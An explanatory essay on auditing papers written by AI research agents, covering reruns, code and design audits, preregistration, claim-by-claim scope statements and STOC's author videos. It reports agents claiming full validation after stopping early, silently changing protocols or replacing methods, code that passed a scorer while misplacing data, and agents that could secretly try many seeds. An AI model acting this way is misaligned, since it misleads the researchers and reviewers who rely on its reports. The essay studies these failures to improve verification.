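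In this audit, all 12 of the ScientistOne scores that the team could fairly rerun came out as reported, all 337 references existed, and 14 of 15 papers described their code accurately. Papers from four other systems passed the score check in 5 to 11 of 12 cases and the code comparison in 3 to 12 of 15. Yet an AI reviewer accepted only 6 of ScientistOne's 15 papers and gave them an average of 2.3 out of 4 for soundness. Three papers on the same task got overall scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. Meng and colleagues attribute the rejections to claims that their verifier did not fully cover, such as calling a solution "near-optimal". AI reviewers also respond to framing, so their verdicts are weak evidence of bad reasoning, but they do show that reviewers can still find much to dispute in papers that pass nearly every audit check.

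One of the ScientistOne papers passed its audit despite a serious flaw. The task was to rearrange a table of data so that a language model could reuse more of the text it had already processed. The submitted code reordered the columns differently in different blocks of rows and then restored the original headings, which left values under the wrong headings. The scoring program counted rows and characters but didn't check whether values had stayed in their columns. Only one of five AI judges objected, and the audit went by majority vote. The score was reproducible, but it did not show that the code had found a better layout for the original table.

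A third audit, *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, September 2026), explicitly does not assess conclusions. It started with 188 repositories from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve on published models, but had to set aside 92, mostly because data or model files were unavailable. Of the other 96, 33 reproduced their reported numbers, and 8 of those 33 had code that did not match the report. The team's tool, ReAgent, caught 7 of the 8 by reading the code.

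Some of the problems ReAgent looks for affect the inference. People found that test data or labels had leaked into the development of 7 repositories, which makes a test score a less reliable predictor of performance on new data. But Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a repository can match its report perfectly and still contain a flawed experiment or a wrong conclusion. People also have to spend time checking ReAgent's warnings. Its published accuracy figures imply that it flagged 39 of the 96 repositories for mismatches in the code, 16 of them wrongly.

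### Audits of the experiment's design

A design audit tests whether the experiment could support the claim. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built one, ABE-Ralph, for agents that reproduce published machine learning papers. Before the agent starts, a contract lists the parts of the method it must build, the data, the baselines, the measure of success and the computing budget. If the computer runs out of memory, for example, the agent may process fewer images at a time but may not shrink them from 256 to 64 pixels across.

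After the run, ABE-Ralph compares the structure of the code with the original method, and a language-based check looks for shortcuts in the logic. A numerical check requires two things:

- the new method beats the baseline, or loses to it, as in the original paper
- the result is within a set tolerance of the published one

In 30 attempts at reproduction, 93% of the runs executed robustly, which is 28 of 30. But 17 of the 30 had at least one of the following failures, and some had several:

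| Failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped early but claimed full validation | 16 | It tested one of three required configurations |
| It changed the protocol without saying so | 6 | It trained a model from scratch when the pretrained version would not download |
| It replaced the method | 5 | It used a text lookup in place of a text generator that had failed |
| The small scale reversed the conclusion | 4 | A simple network beat the more elaborate U-Net |
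| It saved correct numbers under the wrong names | 2 | The label for a recall score did not match the required one |

Even if both runs that failed to execute robustly were among the 17, at least 15 of the other 28 had a failure. The last kind is clerical, but the four reversals are cases of correct numbers and a wrong conclusion. The code ran properly and the simple network did perform better. The mistake was to assume that the result would hold at the scale of the original study.

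Yu and colleagues found that removing the numerical check lowered the average score of 44.2 by only 0.7 points, while removing the check on the experiment's logic lowered it by 5.5. The score combines rigour with completeness and reliability, so it doesn't show how many wrong conclusions either check prevented.

ABE-Ralph can recognise a reversed conclusion because it has the original paper's findings to compare against. Relying on those findings is also its main weakness. Suppose the original paper had compared a new optimiser with a badly tuned AdamW, as many papers did. A contract copied from that paper would contain the same unfair baseline. If an agent tuned AdamW properly and the new optimiser's advantage disappeared, the numerical check would reject the more accurate result.

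New research has no published answer to compare with. For such tasks, ABE-Ralph sets limits on the search and uses an outside program to score the solution. It matched or beat the best known result on 5 of 23 tasks, but a score can't confirm an explanation of why the solution works.

Other audits don't need the original answer. *The Story is Not the Science* describes MechEvalAgent, which examines research on the inner workings of neural networks. It assesses whether the experiments make sense together, whether the results reproduce and whether the findings generalise. The last of these checks tests an interpretive claim. MechEvalAgent agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and raised 51 issues they had missed. Eulig's test under changed conditions and the random-gene audit of Kosmos don't need a reference paper either, but someone has to know which condition or comparison would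 expose the error.

### Rules fixed before the results

An agent that has already seen its results can often find a conclusion to fit them. This is harder when a rule fixed in advance specifies what result would support the claim, what would refute it, and which rival explanation the experiment must exclude.

*Reproducibility* (2025) recommends that AI researchers register their plans publicly, so that reviewers can tell predictions from explanations formed after the fact. AI conferences and journals did not require this at the time. Researchers in other fields report that registering plans adds stress and makes projects longer, but they still recommend it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that a plan should settle when AI agents are the subjects of an experiment, including the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and what to report. A research agent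 that tests other models is just as free to vary these choices.

For the regulariser paper, a useful plan would compare three networks: the plain one, one with the redundancy penalty, and one with a different penalty that shrinks the weights just as much but leaves the correlations alone. The agent would train each with 20 new seeds. The explanation would gain support if the redundancy penalty beat the weight-shrinking penalty by at least 0.5 points on average, and would fail otherwise.

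With 20 runs each, the difference between two averages again has a standard error of about 0.16 points. The lead will pass the threshold more than 99% of the time if redundancy accounts for a real gain of 0.9 points, and less than once in a thousand attempts if the smaller weights account for all of it. If both contribute and redundancy accounts for half the gain, the lead will pass about 38% of the time, so the plan should also reserve a range of results for "undecided". The whole experiment takes 60 training runs.

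A rule can be useless even when the agent follows it. Suppose the agent registers that falling correlations and rising accuracy will support its explanation. Both would also happen if the smaller weights caused the gain, so the explanation would pass whether or not it was true. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) presents a system that checks acceptance criteria before any code runs and looks for the required files afterwards. These checks can stop an agent from calling a task complete when its files are missing or a run has failed, but they don't ensure that the criteria are a good test of a scientific claim.

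Registered reports help with weak rules because reviewers can demand a better rule before the experiment. Acceptance in advance also removes one reason to depart from the rule. But the review takes up experts' time and delays the work, and an agent that needs six days for a whole study might wait weeks for someone to approve its plan.

An agent can also ignore its own rule, as happened in some runs of the immigration experiment, so a separate program or person should apply it. An agent can secretly try dozens of seeds and then "predict" the result of the best one. A registry could prevent this by drawing the seeds itself after it receives the plan. There is little direct evidence yet on how much these measures would improve the conclusions of AI-written papers.

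### Statements of what nobody checked

Most papers will not get a 60-run experiment. Their checkers can at least say which claims they left alone. After a rerun and a basic citation check, a statement for the regulariser paper might read:

| Claim | Checked | Not checked |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy was 81.2% without the penalty and 82.1% with it | The original code and seeds gave both figures again | Other seeds |
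| The penalty raises accuracy | One run of each network | Whether the gain survives new seeds and equal tuning |
| It does so by making features less redundant | Nothing | Whether smaller weights explain the gain |
| Penalising redundancy helps image classifiers | One network on one dataset | All others |
| Redundant features are known to harm accuracy | The three cited articles exist | Whether they support the sentence |

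The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the proceedings of many computing conferences, already uses separate artifact badges for different kinds of check. Some badges cover whether the files are available and whether they work. "Results Reproduced" means that another team obtained the paper's main results with some help from the authors' files, and "Results Replicated" means that another team obtained them without those files.

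These badges describe who did what more exactly than a general stamp of approval. But they show only what passed, and "results" is ambiguous. A reader of the regulariser paper could take its main result to be the 82.1%, the 0.9-point gain or the explanation. The claim-by-claim statement makes that misunderstanding less likely. It should also weaken the implied truth effect, because a reader no longer has to guess whether a claim without a warning has passed a check.

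Such a statement takes little work to write, though someone has to separate the claims, and an agent could draft it. It adds no evidence for the explanation, and it doesn't help people who read only the abstract unless the abstract also includes "we did not test this explanation."

### Having an author explain the work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying a check on authors. Every paper submitted for 2027 needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains it. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the field. The *Call for Papers* also requires every listed author to be human, limits each to five submissions and makes the papers public. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use.

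STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the presenter to cover why the problem matters, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. They allow AI help with the slides but not an AI-generated presenter. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, though they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The video can't correct an error or supply a missing proof.

A recorded talk can show whether a person understands the theorem and can say why it is interesting, which a formal proof check cannot. It is much weaker evidence that an explanation is true. Ioffe and Szegedy could no doubt have given a clear talk on why batch normalisation reduces internal covariate shift, a claim that later work disputed. Authors can also rehearse a script, and reviewers can't interrupt a recording with questions.

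The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions. At 25 minutes each, watching every video once would take 500 to 670 hours, or five to seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. That is manageable for STOC, but ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, and videos of the same length for all of them would run for 25,000 hours. STOC describes all its new rules as experiments and has not yet reported how well they worked.

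### Whether a partial check is better than none

A supporter of component checks could reply that most papers get no check at all, and that catching invented numbers is worthwhile even if the explanation goes untested. This is right about the information a check provides, since even a narrow check can catch mismatches that readers would miss.

But more information can lead to a worse decision if the reader misunderstands it. Suppose a researcher will build on the explanation without testing it only if it seems at least 70% likely to be right. With no check, the researcher puts the probability at 51%, as in the earlier calculation, and runs a test first. After a successful rerun with a clear statement of its scope, the estimate rises to 60%, and the researcher still runs the test. If the researcher misreads the pass as support for the whole paper and raises the estimate to 80%, they skip the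 test and build on an explanation that has a 40% chance of being wrong.

A different researcher might have trusted the paper without the rerun. The rerun helps that person even without a scope statement, because it removes the 14.5% of papers in which the number was wrong. Partial checks therefore help most where people already rely on unchecked papers. They can do harm where people would otherwise have looked more closely, and a scope statement is an easy way to prevent that.

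### When an audit gets too much credit

Readers can overrate an audit of claims just as they overrate a rerun. Meng and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that their checks on ScientistOne cover "structural integrity, not scientific correctness or novelty". In July, Meng and Pfister (2026) concluded in *Science One Framework*, a post on Google's research site, that AI agents "can produce rigorous, trustworthy and highly competitive scientific research", although the audit still had no check for conclusions.

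As an example of rival systems misdescribing their work, the post also cites a paper that advertises a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" but whose code is a simple fixed procedure. In the May paper, that example comes from one of ScientistOne's own papers. Developers can evidently omit a technical paper's qualifications when they summarize their own work, so the scope of a result has to be stated wherever the result is reported.

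Developers can measure how often an audit misses a bad inference without relying on a second audit, which would itself need checking. They could take papers with correct numbers, plant unsupported conclusions in some of them, and count how many the audit catches and how many sound papers it wrongly flags. Suppose the audit passes 90% of sound inferences and 40% of unsound ones. If a paper's numbers are right and its inference has a 0.60 chance of being sound, a pass would raise that chance to 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.16), or 0.77. This mediocre audit of the reasoning would therefore raise the chance by 0.17, compared with 0.09 for a perfect rerun of the code. Agents' own errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the real benefit could be smaller.
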